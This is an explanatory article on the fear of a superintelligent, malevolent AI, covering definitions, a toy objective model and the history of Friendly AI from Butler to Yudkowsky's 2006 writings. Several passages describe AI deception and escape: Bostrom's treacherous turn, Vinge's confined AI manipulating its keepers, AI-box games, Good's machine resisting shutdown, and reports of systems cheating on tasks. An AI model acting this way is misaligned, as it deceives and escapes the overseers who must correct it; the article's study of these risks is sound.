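# The fear of a superintelligent and malevolent AI

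## What does it mean for a superintelligence to be malevolent?

The fear of a superintelligent and malevolent AI is that people will build a machine far more intelligent than themselves, with aims so hostile to them that we would call a person with the same aims evil. In most versions, the machine arrives at the end of a runaway growth in machine intelligence, the "singularity", and by then nobody can correct it or turn it off. It might kill everyone, or it might keep people alive and make them suffer.

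Films made one form of this picture famous. In *Terminator*, the computer system Skynet sends out robots to gun people down, and Eden (2016) complains in *The Singularity Controversy* that much of the public now takes "singularity" to mean this plot. In a short essay, *What about the Singularity?*, BJK (2006) imagines an AI with human-level intelligence and ample time to use it. The AI might decide to destroy humanity, "or do so accidentally while learning something else". It might also just leave, and its makers would come back on Monday to find it gone. BJK allows that people in 2050 may laugh at all this, as people now laugh at the Los Alamos scientists who thought the first atomic bomb test might ignite the atmosphere.

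People who speak of a "malevolent" AI often have in mind both an AI that decides to destroy humanity and one that does so by accident, though the two are very different.

### The basic terms

A *superintelligence* is a system that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field of thought. A machine that beats everyone at chess but is useless at anything else doesn't qualify. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, think AI could become superhuman in narrow areas such as mathematics long before it does so in general. They also report that present systems sometimes cheat on tasks, disobey instructions and fail at debugging work that experienced researchers can finish, so nobody has yet built a superintelligence by this definition. Their co-author Pachocki, the chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, expects something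 close to one. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he recalls that research results in mid-2023 convinced him he would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in his lifetime.

An *intelligence explosion* is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that capability grows faster and faster. As Chan and colleagues describe it, AI systems take over a growing share of AI research, which has the same effect as hiring more and faster researchers. This larger workforce builds better systems, which enlarge the workforce again. Years of progress would take months or less. The loop can also stall, for instance if the difficulty of finding new advances grows faster than the workforce. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains from automation are not yet large enough to set off an explosion, and that the newest systems are probably getting close.

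The *singularity* is the point after which machine intelligence drives events beyond human prediction or control, and "post-singularity" describes the time that follows. Writers use the term loosely. Muehlhauser (2012) treats "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" as two names for the same fairly quick progression from human-level AI to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. Eden finds three ingredients in every careful account of a singularity: superintelligence, acceleration, and a discontinuity, which he compares to the event horizon of a black hole because nobody outside can see past it. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whom Eden discusses, accepts the first two but sees no special break in history. It helps to distinguish the explosion, which is a process, from the singularity, which is a point in time, because a superintelligence could arrive slowly and still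 end up beyond anyone's control.

These definitions leave open whether the result is good or bad for people. Muehlhauser holds that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything we value and that a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously. The outcome depends in large part on the resulting system's goals.

In this setting a goal is an *objective*, a rule that ranks outcomes from better to worse. A system with an objective compares the actions open to it, estimates where each would lead, and takes the one with the highest-ranking expected result. Saying that it "wants" that result is shorthand. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that a procedure can rank actions this way without consciousness or emotion. It also cautions that developers who train a system with a reward cannot assume that the finished system pursues that reward.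 So an objective is a model of how a system behaves, and for some systems it may be a poor one. Where the model fits, a *final* goal is something the system pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental* goal is something it pursues because it helps with something else, as most people pursue money.

### Three meanings of "malevolent"

*Final malice* is the desire to harm people as an end in itself. The clearest sign of it is that a system gives up other things it values in order to hurt people. A malicious system also keeps hurting them after they have stopped being a threat or an obstacle.

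*Instrumental hostility* is harming people as a means to some other goal. A system might attack the engineers who could shut it down, because a shutdown would end its work. If it had an easier way to keep running, it would have no further reason to attack them.

An *indifferent* superintelligence gives human welfare no weight, positive or negative, so any harm it does to people is a side effect. Eden's example is people who destroy an anthill while building a motorway, though they have nothing against ants.

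These meanings overlap. Final malice and indifference describe what a system values, while instrumental hostility describes how harm serves its plans. A system that is wholly indifferent to people, or even one that cares about them somewhat, can therefore be instrumentally hostile. Eden puts everything short of hatred under "indifference" and uses pig farming as an example alongside the anthill, since people keep pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, not because they want to enslave the species. But the two cases differ. Rerouting the road would save the ants, because they only happen to live in its path, whereas the farmer needs the pig's body, so the pig can't be spared in the same way.

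Some authors use "malevolence" more widely still. *Godseed* (2014), a paper on designing benevolent AI, prefers "malice" to "evil" because people disagree so much about what is evil, while malice at least has a basis in law. It identifies the most common feature of malevolence as putting oneself first, even where there is no selfish reward. On that account, an AI that took the world's resources for its own projects would show this feature even if it wished no one ill. This stretches the word a long way, but it explains why two writers can agree on everything a system would do and still disagree about whether to call it malevolent.

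### Judging the act and judging the motive

Part of that disagreement is much older than AI. Philosophers disagree about whether calling something evil should be a judgment of what it did or why it did it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Evil* (2013) sets out the main positions. Claudia Card defines evils as "reasonably foreseeable intolerable harms produced by inexcusable wrongs", and deliberately leaves out the perpetrators' motives because she wants a theory that attends to the suffering of victims. Other philosophers think evil requires a particular state of mind, such as malice, pleasure in doing wrong, or a desire to destroy others for its own sake.

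Most cases of indifference fall between these two ends, and many philosophers are willing to call them evil. Matthew Kramer lists sadism, heartlessness and recklessness as motives for evil action, and only sadism involves wanting the victim to suffer. Todd Calder gives the example of someone who routinely runs down pedestrians because he doesn't care about their well-being, and who feels nothing while doing it. He still seems to be an evil person. Calder's test for an evil act is whether the agent, for the sake of an unworthy goal, desires either the victim's serious harm or a state of affairs in which the victim can't escape it. A machine that wanted every field and river for its factories, and knew that people would starve as a result, fits the second condition quite well.

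It is hard to call a machine malevolent in the literal sense because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, everyone in the debate agrees that only a morally responsible agent can do evil. Hurricanes and rattlesnakes do great harm without doing evil. It is unclear whether a superintelligence would be morally responsible, and philosophers disagree even about psychopaths, the nearest human case. Some hold that a person who is entirely unmoved by moral considerations has not really understood that his acts are wrong. Others think the intellectual ability to tell right from wrong is enough for responsibility. A superintelligence could presumably predict with great accuracy which acts people would condemn, so the second group could hold it responsible even if it were indifferent to morality, while the first group could not.

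The phrase "malevolent by human standards" therefore likens the machine's conduct or aims to those we would call evil in a person, but leaves open whether the machine is a moral agent.

Final malice, as defined here, also requires less than the malice philosophers have traditionally attributed to the devil. Immanuel Kant thought that people always act from either the moral law or self-love, and that only a devil could do wrong just because it is wrong. A system can have final malice without having any view about what is wrong, as long as its objective ranks outcomes with more suffering above outcomes with less.

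A superintelligence could harm humanity without hating it, because poorly specified objectives, human misuse and bad institutional incentives can all cause harm. For this reason, Sienicki and Sienicki argue that asking whether AI will hate humanity offers little guidance about the mechanisms researchers should investigate. But motive can still matter, since two systems with the same abilities and different objectives may choose very different plans.

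### A toy objective

Suppose a system scores each plan open to it with the formula

U = T + wH

and carries out the plan with the highest score. T is task output, the thing that the system's builders asked for. H is the change in human welfare that the plan would bring about. The weight w fixes how much people count: a positive w means that the system favours human welfare, zero means indifference, and a negative w is final malice. The example is illustrative and its numbers are invented. No real system has an objective this simple, and a single number for human welfare hides every disagreement about what welfare is.

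The system has four plans to choose from. It can do nothing, do its task while sharing resources with people, take everything for the task, or spend resources on hurting people.

| Plan | T | H | U if w = 1 | U if w = 0.5 | U if w = 0 | U if w = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share resources | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Take everything | 100 | −50 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 150 |
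| Hurt people | 40 | −200 | −160 | −60 | 40 | 240 |
| Plan chosen | | | Share | Take everything | Take everything | Hurt people |

When w = 1, the system gives a unit of human welfare the same weight as a unit of output. Taking everything scores 100 for the task minus 50 for the harm, or 50, which is less than the 60 for sharing.

When w = 0, harm doesn't affect the sum, and taking everything has the highest total, 100. The system gains nothing from the harm itself, so it would switch to a harmless plan with T = 101 if there were one.

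With w = −1, each unit of harm adds to the score, so hurting people scores highest, at 40 + 200 = 240. The system gives up 60 units of output, compared with taking everything, in order to do more harm, and its willingness to make that trade is the mark of final malice. It does four times as much harm to people as an indifferent system would (200 units rather than 50).

In the column for w = 0.5, the system cares about people, counting their welfare at half the value of its task. That is more consideration than many humans give to strangers, yet the system still takes everything, because doing so scores 75 and sharing scores 60. Sharing wins only when 60 is greater than 100 − 50w, which means that w must exceed 0.8. A positive w is therefore not enough unless it is also large relative to what the system gains by taking everything. The 0.8 threshold depends on the numbers in the table. If taking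 everything produced an output of 1,000 instead of 100, w would have to exceed 18.8.

Similarly, a system with a negative weight prefers hurting people to taking everything only when 40 − 200w is greater than 100 − 50w, which means w is below −0.4. A system with w = −0.3 wants people to suffer but still takes everything, because in this example cruelty would reduce its output too much. Every weight between −0.4 and 0.8 leads to the same plan, so an observer who saw the system seize the world's resources could not tell from that one act whether it was mildly fond of people, indifferent to them or mildly malicious.

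The formula has no separate weight for instrumental hostility, which enters through T. Suppose that people who keep their share of the resources also keep interrupting the system's work, so that sharing yields an output of 20 instead of 60. Even the system with w = 1 then takes everything, because taking everything scores 50 and sharing scores 20. Its weight on people's welfare is still 1, but that is too small to make up for the output lost to their interruptions.

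### What the fear depends on

How much people should fear such a machine depends first on its goals, which the toy example represents by the sign and size of w. If w is negative, the machine is malevolent, like the ones in films. If w is zero, or positive but too small, the machine can ruin people without malice.

The kind of malevolence also depends on how the system acquired its objective. The formula takes w as given, but a real system's objective has several possible origins, which are not equally likely. A designer could leave out human welfare by oversight, training could instil something other than what the developers rewarded, or somebody could build in hostility on purpose. Any argument that one kind of malevolence is improbable has to be about these origins.

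The system's choice also depends on whether it has the power to get what it wants. If it is too weak to carry out the last two plans in the table, every value of w leads to the same choice, and even the malicious system shares, because 60 is more than 0.

A superintelligence's motives are hard to judge from its behaviour. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an unfriendly AI behaves well while people can still stop it and shows its real aims only once they can't. *Agency in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) takes up this scenario and argues that an altruistic superintelligence could have the same agentive properties as a hostile one. Human monitors can look for warning signs, but that works only if the system does not mislead them. If a system has never had the chance to take everything, a long record of sharing is weak evidence about its motives.

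## Where did the fear of a hostile superintelligence come from?

### From Butler to Good

The fear is older than the computer. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, sent a newspaper a letter headed *Darwin among the Machines*. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute when he wrote *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), puts the letter first in a timeline of the idea that AI could be a catastrophe. Butler argued that people were creating their own successors by giving machines more power and more ability to regulate themselves, and that in time "we shall find ourselves the inferior race". He called for every machine to be destroyed.

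Butler did not expect the machines to be cruel, though. He thought they would keep people much as people keep horses and dogs, and would treat them kindly because machines would need humans for maintenance and reproduction. This isn't malevolence in any of the three senses. Butler does call for a war in the letter, but it is a war by humans against the machines.

In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing said he expected machines that could learn and improve their own abilities to "outstrip our feeble powers" soon after they began to think. He said people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. He did not attribute hostility or any other motive to them.

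Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, argued in a 1960 *Science* article that a machine could do harm by carrying out its instructions. lukeprog's timeline oddly omits him, although safety researchers still repeat the argument he made in that article, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. One of his examples was a program that had learned to beat its own author at draughts. A machine like that might act so fast that people would see what it was doing only when it was too late to stop it, so its makers had to be sure that the purpose they gave it was the one they really wanted. It would ignore anything they left out. Wiener recalled W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death.

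I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described an "explosion" of machine intelligence in 1959. He saw that it could lead to utopia or to extermination, and thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. His better-known 1965 paper calls the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) quotes Good's condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

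By 1970 Good had worked out why an off switch might not help. The machine could recommend its own operators, arrange good pay for them, and pick older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. It could encourage the public to ridicule its opponents as "Ludditeniks", and if that failed, it could have them imprisoned or executed. This hostility is almost purely instrumental, since the machine would act against these people only because they might switch it off.

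Good wasn't sure that human extinction would be the worst result. He wrote that if machines could not be conscious, a world with only machines would have zero value, and he ranked that above societies in which most people live in misery.

### Two machines in fiction

The idea of a machine that hates people came from fiction. In Harlan Ellison's *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream* (1967), the great powers build underground computers to run a world war that has become too complicated for people. One of these computers, AM, becomes conscious, absorbs the others and kills everyone on Earth except five people. When the story opens, it has been torturing them for 109 years. AM hates its makers because they gave it a mind but no freedom to use it. The war is over and the survivors are no danger to AM, so the torture serves no further purpose, which makes AM a clear case of final malice.

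lukeprog's timeline lists Ellison's story by title only, as a further example of an arms race for superintelligence. It does not mention the torture.

Skynet is as deadly as AM, but in *Terminator 2* (1991) it acts in self-defence. Its operators panic when it becomes self-aware and try to shut it down. It responds by firing nuclear missiles at Russia, because it expects the Russian counter-attack to kill its enemies at home. Afterwards it hunts the survivors, who are fighting back. Good's machine would have had the same reason to act.

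### From Vinge to *The Artilect War*

John von Neumann had used the word "singularity" in the 1950s, but Burden credits a 1993 essay by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, with popularizing it as a name for the moment when machines overtake people. Vinge adopted Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and wrote more bluntly than Good about its possible outcomes, which included the "physical extinction of the human race".

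Vinge also argued that nobody could keep a superintelligence locked up. If you were confined to your house with limited access to outside data, he wrote, and your masters thought a million times more slowly than you, then within a few years of your own time you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. The prisoner in this example manipulates its masters in order to get out, and needn't resent them. Vinge thought that, once free, such a machine would be no more humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. The machine he described is indifferent to people, and any hostility it shows is a means to its own ends.

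Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the worry to a much larger readership with *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay in *Wired* in April 2000. He discussed intelligent robots together with genetic engineering and nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. All three could produce things that copy themselves, and small groups could potentially misuse them. When Joy writes about evil, he has in mind the people who would gain this power. His robots threaten humanity as a superior species threatens a competitor, out of something closer to indifference than hatred. He proposed giving up the most dangerous lines of research entirely, which he called "relinquishment".

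In *The Artilect War* (2005), Hugo de Garis, who had spent years trying to build artificial brains, predicted a war that would divide humanity between "Cosmists", who want to build godlike machines or "artilects", and "Terrans", who would kill to prevent it. He expected the war to break out late in this century and kill billions of people, but he based that number largely on extending the rising death tolls of past wars, which is thin evidence. He also feared that an artilect might wipe people out as casually as people swat mosquitoes. In his book, the hatred is between humans, and the machines are again indifferent.

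### The Singularity Institute

The Singularity Institute, the non-profit that led early work on Friendly AI, grew out of a plan to build a superintelligence as fast as possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher then about twenty, set out the plan in *The Plan to Singularity* (1999). He wanted to build a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person and redesign itself until it was far more intelligent. He set 2010 as the target and thought 2005 would be better. He was in a hurry because he considered nanotechnology the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. The roboticist Hans Moravec had argued similarly in 1988 that intelligent machines threaten our existence, but that a more capable civilisation can deal better with the other things that might destroy it.

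The plan called for open-source software, an AI industry and a non-profit to fund the work. It also urged supporters to be ready to oppose or evade AI regulation, and mentioned a move to Australia or China as a last resort. Once the seed AI had improved itself enough, it would "decide what to do next".

Leaving that decision to the machine made sense to Yudkowsky because of what he believed about morality. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, one of a series of blog posts from 2008, he wrote that in 1997 he had thought any superintelligence would automatically do what was right, and would understand what that was better than people could. He had an argument for going ahead even if he was unsure. If anything was truly right, the superintelligence would find it and do it. He could ignore the possibility that nothing was right, because then no outcome would be worse than any other. He concluded that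 building a superintelligence was the right thing to do, if anything was.

Eliezer Yudkowsky didn't assume that people would enjoy the result of a singularity. He recalls in *Could Anything Be Right?* that in 1999, for all he knew, morality could require the extermination of the human species, and he saw no virtue in opposing it if it did. Nick Bostrom objected on a mailing list that people may already know a few simple moral truths. If one of them is that people now alive should have a chance to survive, he argued, it is unclear whether people should bring about a singularity whatever the risk.

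Brian Atkins, Sabine Stoeckel and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Its tax returns for 2000 to 2006 give its mission as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". This sounds more careful than the founders' plan, but charities complete a return after the year it covers, so "Friendly" may reflect what the founders thought in 2001. *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky's announcement from spring 2001, listed "goal architectures for benevolence" among the institute's subjects but still gave its long-term purpose as bringing about the singularity directly.

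### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky's first doubt came in 2000 and seemed minor to him. Some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life turned out to be meaningless. Atkins, who was paying for the institute, would presumably be one of them, and Yudkowsky didn't want to take his money under false pretences. So he began working out a fallback morality that programmers could write into the machine in case it found none of its own. *That Tiny Note of Discord* treats this as the decisive step, because for the first time he had to think about morality as something an engineer would need to specify.

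Yudkowsky begins *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a design of nearly book length, by asking whether an AI's actions will be "benevolent or malevolent, safe or uncaring, helpful or hostile". He defines Friendly AI as AI that benefits people and doesn't harm them, and calls Skynet "obviously unFriendly". But he doesn't think Skynet is a good guide to the problem. Much of the early part is about anthropomorphism, the habit of reading human traits into other things. He thinks selfishness is a product of evolution, and that an AI would not acquire it just by being intelligent. He also traces stories about wars between people and AIs back to human social instincts.

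*Creating Friendly AI* also considers an AI that is simply indifferent to people. A sceptic imagines that people ask an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and it turns the whole Solar System into computing hardware to do so, exterminating humanity in the process. Yudkowsky replied that everyone who hears the story knows at once that the AI has behaved in an unfriendly way, so an AI that fully understood how people make such judgements might avoid the mistake.

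Yudkowsky later wrote that none of this changed his strategy much. His *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* describes Friendly AI in 2001 as a contingency plan for "the unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless". He was still in a hurry, and the institute planned to start coding as soon as it had the money. Because he admitted his error a little at a time, he could keep repairing the old plan, and even in 2002 he wasn't certain that his 1997 plan would have failed.

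Yudkowsky dates the real break with his earlier thinking to late 2002. By then he thought of an AI as an optimization process, which steers the world towards whatever its objective ranks highest, and nothing guarantees that the objective is moral. When he asked what his 1997 designs would actually have done, he concluded that they would have killed everyone, including him. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he writes that he had known in theory that a project could fail, but had never felt that "Nature was allowed to kill me". He decided to stop and admit that he didn't yet know how to build a safe AI.

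These posts are the main evidence for the story, but they may not be fully reliable. Yudkowsky wrote them six or more years after the event as lessons in admitting mistakes, and such lessons work best if the younger self is very wrong. His documents from the time don't always match the posts. *Creating Friendly AI* describes the stakes as "simply, the future of humanity", which hardly sounds like a contingency plan. The 2008 account also presents his retreat from an open-source project as one effect of his new doubts, but in a note added to *The Plan to Singularity* he says he had come to think that a small private team could build a seed AI with fewer resources. The change itself is not much in doubt, but it may have been less sudden than he remembers.

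Other sources date the turn differently, partly because they are dating different things. Timelines gives 2000 to 2003 for Yudkowsky's "coming of age", and seems to rely on the same 2008 posts. Burden finds it unclear when the institute stopped trying to speed up advanced AI and turned to its dangers, and notes that Yudkowsky considers most of his pre-2002 work obsolete. Some histories choose 2005, based on the institute's activities after it moved that year from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area. The turn could also be dated to 2007, when the mission statement in the institute's tax returns first mentioned "safe" AI and a research community.

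Yudkowsky dates his own change of mind to late 2002. The institute took longer. In 2003 it cancelled Flare, a programming language it had started in 2001 to help build a superhuman AI, but that April Yudkowsky was still looking for "extremely bright programmers".

Yudkowsky's worries had also become more specific. In 2002 and 2005 he tested Vinge's claim about confinement by playing a locked-up AI trying to persuade a human gatekeeper to release it. Timelines lists three of these games, and the gatekeeper gave in each time. Three volunteers arguing with a person can't show much about a superintelligence, but the games made it harder to assume that a human guard would hold out. In 2004 he proposed a goal for an AI, Coherent Extrapolated Volition, which was to do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, wherever their wishes agreed. Burden points out that the proposal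 leaves open how much agreement this requires, and that Yudkowsky meant it as a design philosophy, not a blueprint.

### How AI researchers received the idea

*Wired* introduced Friendly AI to the general public on 19 April 2001, in Declan McCullagh's article *Making HAL Your Pal*. McCullagh wrote in the first sentence that Yudkowsky "has devoted his young life to an undeniably unusual pursuit". He also included a quotation from an AI researcher, which was probably unflattering, judging by Yudkowsky's reply, which McCullagh circulated the same day. In that reply, *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines*, Yudkowsky (2001) had no objection to the quotation, but remarked that a distinguished scientist's hostility neither proves nor disproves a controversial theory.

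His main complaint was that the article had a lot about him and almost nothing about the idea. A reader who knew cognitive science would have found nothing in it to assess. He wished McCullagh had at least said that friendliness is "not imposed, it's what the AI *wants* to do". He was also exasperated by people who were angry that the institute had no code, when it said so openly and was asking for money to write some.

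Researchers had understandable reasons to be wary. Yudkowsky had attended neither high school nor college, as he says in the same message, and he was asking people to fund a machine that would transform the world. These are reasons to doubt that the institute could build such a machine, but they have no bearing on whether somebody else's would be dangerous.

The idea had some admirers. *Creating Friendly AI* opens with praise from Ben Goertzel, an AI developer who later became the institute's director of research, and Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology. The institute chose these endorsements, so they are weak evidence of opinion in the field.

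In posts from 2008, Yudkowsky lists the replies he used to hear from people who hoped to build human-level AI. Some said that Friendly AI was too hard. Others said that there was no time for it because humanity might destroy itself before anyone finished the work, or that a team that stopped to work on safety would lose to one that didn't. He admits that he once used the last argument himself. This is only his recollection of his opponents, but none of them denies the danger in the replies he reports.

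People outside these circles were more doubtful about the whole subject. The astronomer Martin Rees took the risk of global catastrophe seriously enough to write *Our Final Century* (2003), but Burden quotes him as placing Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe". The standard university textbook on AI, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, did not mention Friendly AI until its third edition, in December 2009.

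## How did the fear shape AI safety work around 2006?

Very few people worked on the dangers of superintelligence in 2006. Yudkowsky, by then a research fellow of the Singularity Institute, wrote that Friendly AI was "entirely off the radar". He thought AI researchers felt daring enough just discussing human-level AI in public. That year the institute found a rich backer and held its first large conference, and Yudkowsky wrote a new introduction to Friendly AI. The people involved mostly worried that well-meaning programmers would make a mistake, and none of them were preparing for a war with machines.

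### Money from Peter Thiel

In February 2006 Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the payments company PayPal, put up $100,000 in matching funds for the institute's "Singularity Challenge". A donor who offers matching funds typically adds a dollar for each dollar that others give, up to the limit. According to Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*, he also joined the institute's advisory board, and he considers a singularity important and desirable. So fear can't have been his only reason for giving, and may not have been the main one.

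The next drive, in May 2007, was for $400,000. The money would pay for a long-term programme to develop "safe, stable self-improving systems", according to Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007). Boing Boing names only Thiel as a backer, while Live Forever Club credits him with half of the matching funds. Half is more likely, because the institute's announcement, reprinted in Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition*, thanked its "matching fund donors" in the plural. In the same announcement, the institute wrote that it existed to confront "the opportunity and the risk" of powerful AI.

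According to notes from Open Philanthropy (2011), the institute had an income of $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel. He was still providing 36% to 50% of the total, so early work on Friendly AI depended heavily on one man's interest.

Yudkowsky wanted considerably more money for the subject, but not too much at once. If the Gates Foundation suddenly offered $100 million, he wrote, a thousand scientists would rewrite their grant proposals to look relevant and produce "a mess of false solutions". He preferred multi-year grants for a few young scientists who had become interested on their own. He thought they would need about ten years to become good at the work, which was a reason to start long before anyone could build a superintelligent AI.

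### The Singularity Summit at Stanford

Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program hosted the first Singularity Summit on 13 May 2006 in the university's Memorial Auditorium, with free admission. The sponsors included the institute and Thiel's hedge fund, and Thiel moderated with Tyler Emerson, the institute's executive director. A month earlier, Yudkowsky (2006) had posted the press release, *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, to the Extropy mailing list, a forum for people who hope to overcome human limits through technology.

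The organisers had assigned each speaker a question. The keynote speaker, Ray Kurzweil, expected civilisation to be "billions of times more intelligent" by the 2040s, and his question was whether the change would be gradual or rapid and how people would stay in control. The novelist Cory Doctorow was to ask whether technology would serve us or control us. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had to estimate the chance that a network of "superminds" would eclipse or absorb humanity within a few decades. Sebastian Thrun, whose team had recently won a $2 million race for driverless cars, was to compare the AI of the time with human skills.

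Bill McKibben, an environmental writer who opposed the enterprise, took part from Maine as a life-size 3D image. MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, a list of the conference's recorded talks, gives the title of his talk as "Being good enough". Todd Davies of the Symbolic Systems Program said in the press release that some people worked to hasten the singularity while others thought it unlikely, or even dangerous. The speakers disagreed about whether a singularity would happen at all, so the dangers of a superintelligence were only one subject among many.

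Nick Bostrom came closest to it. According to the press release, his question was whether superintelligence would help people survive other dangers, such as wars fought with nanotechnology. In the talk itself, which survives in IEET's *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007), he also treated superintelligence as a danger. His subject was existential risk, the risk of an outcome that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He listed "badly programmed superintelligence" among the possible causes of sudden extinction, straight after nanotechnological weapons. He listed "some sort of flawed superintelligence" separately, under futures that realise only a narrow part of what was possible.

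Bostrom wrote that someone might use nanotechnological weapons "deliberately to destroy the world", and he also mentioned a hostile extraterrestrial civilisation. Another scenario he listed was a takeover by a computer copy of one person's brain that became superintelligent through repeated enhancement. He objected that "it should have been all of us rather than just one". He did not mention a superintelligence that hated people.

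Bostrom also cited estimates of the risk of catastrophe from all causes, not just AI. Martin Rees had put it at 50% over the next century, the philosopher John Leslie at 30% over five centuries, and Bostrom himself at 25% in an earlier paper. Bostrom admitted that the numbers were "grabbed from a hat, to some extent". He also pointed out that people who think the risk is high are more likely to write books about it, which makes the agreement among these estimates less impressive. At the end he listed Friendly AI research, disease surveillance and mapping asteroids as things to consider, and said he wasn't claiming that these were the best things to do.

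### The chapter on AI and global risk

On 4 June, three weeks after the Summit, Yudkowsky sent several mailing lists the drafts of two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Bostrom was editing with Milan Ćirković. One chapter was about cognitive biases and the other about AI. In his covering message, *Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) called the AI chapter "the new standard introductory material on Friendly AI" and asked people who linked to *Creating Friendly AI* to link to the new chapter instead. He finished a revised draft on 31 August. Oxford University Press published the book in 2008.

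The June draft was titled *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*. By August the title was *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, and Yudkowsky (2006) explained that AI might also be the solution to other existential risks, so people who ignored it could be ignoring their best hope of survival.

He also apologised for working mostly from his own analysis. He wrote that he had not neglected the major works on the subject; as far as he could tell, there were "no existing major works to cite (as of January 2006)". This was probably close to the truth if "major works" means long technical studies of AI catastrophe. Wiener, Good, Vinge and Joy had already written on the subject, and the chapter cites Good and Vinge. But Good's and Vinge's papers are about whether machines will overtake people, and neither analyses in any detail how an attempt to build a safe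 machine might fail. Bostrom had told the Summit that he knew of only about four books from the previous decade on existential risk of any kind.

Yudkowsky thought few people would choose to destroy the world, so he was especially worried that somebody might do it by mistake. Hardly anyone would press a button they knew would cause a global catastrophe, but people might press it confidently if they were sure it did something else. He feared that AI researchers would make this kind of mistake. They might build an intelligent program from parts that worked, without much understanding of how the whole thing worked, and believe it would be friendly because they had meant it to be.

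He divided such mistakes into two kinds, which he called informal and fuzzy.

A *philosophical failure* is choosing the wrong goal, so that the AI works exactly as its builders planned but still doesn't benefit anyone. Yudkowsky's example is a programmer who sincerely believes in communism and builds an AI to put it into practice. The early communists were idealists who predicted that people would be happier and work shorter hours, and they were wrong. An AI with the goal of making people's lives better could discover this and change its plans, but an AI with communism itself as its goal would have no reason to, because the programmer gave it the means as a goal instead of the end. He thought the same would happen with libertarianism or any other political system the programmer favored.

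A *technical failure* is building a system that runs as programmed but doesn't pursue the goal its builders intended. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a story about the US Army that he warned might be apocryphal. Researchers wanted a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to spot camouflaged tanks. They trained it on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, and it then correctly classified another 100 photographs that they had held back. When the Pentagon ran its own tests, the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of the tanks.

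The held-back photographs couldn't reveal the error because they had the same flaw as the others. Yudkowsky argued that an AI might similarly behave well while it was weaker than its programmers, and go wrong only when greater power put it in situations its training had never covered.

Both kinds of failure complicate the toy objective U = T + wH, because a machine needs a way to measure H, the change in human welfare. If the programmer picks a bad definition of welfare, or the machine learns to measure something that only correlated with welfare during training, a large w makes things worse because the machine will sacrifice everything else for the wrong quantity.

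### The exchange with Bill Hibbard

Yudkowsky chose a proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, as a real example of one that would fail technically. In his 2001 article *Super-intelligent machines*, Hibbard had argued that laws would not keep intelligent machines safe and that designers should instead give them emotions, chiefly "unconditional love for all humans". Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness rewarded them and human unhappiness punished them. This is a form of *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns from rewards and penalties which behaviour to repeat.

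Yudkowsky asked whether a network trained on smiling faces would also count a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. If it did, and if it controlled a superintelligence, the machine could get far more reward from tiny smiley faces than from living people. He asked whether the galaxy would then end up "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces".

Hibbard objected on 5 June 2006, the day after the draft went out, in a message headed *Re: Two draft papers*. He said he had never proposed using neural networks like the army's. He also argued that a superintelligence "will certainly not be fooled" by a smiley face, because by the time anybody can build one, it will recognise human expressions better than people do. Finally, he said the quotation was out of date, because in 2004 he had replaced the hard-wired values with two simultaneous learning processes. One would keep learning to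 recognise people and their happiness, rewarded by the agreement of the people it already recognised. The other would learn how to act, rewarded by their happiness.

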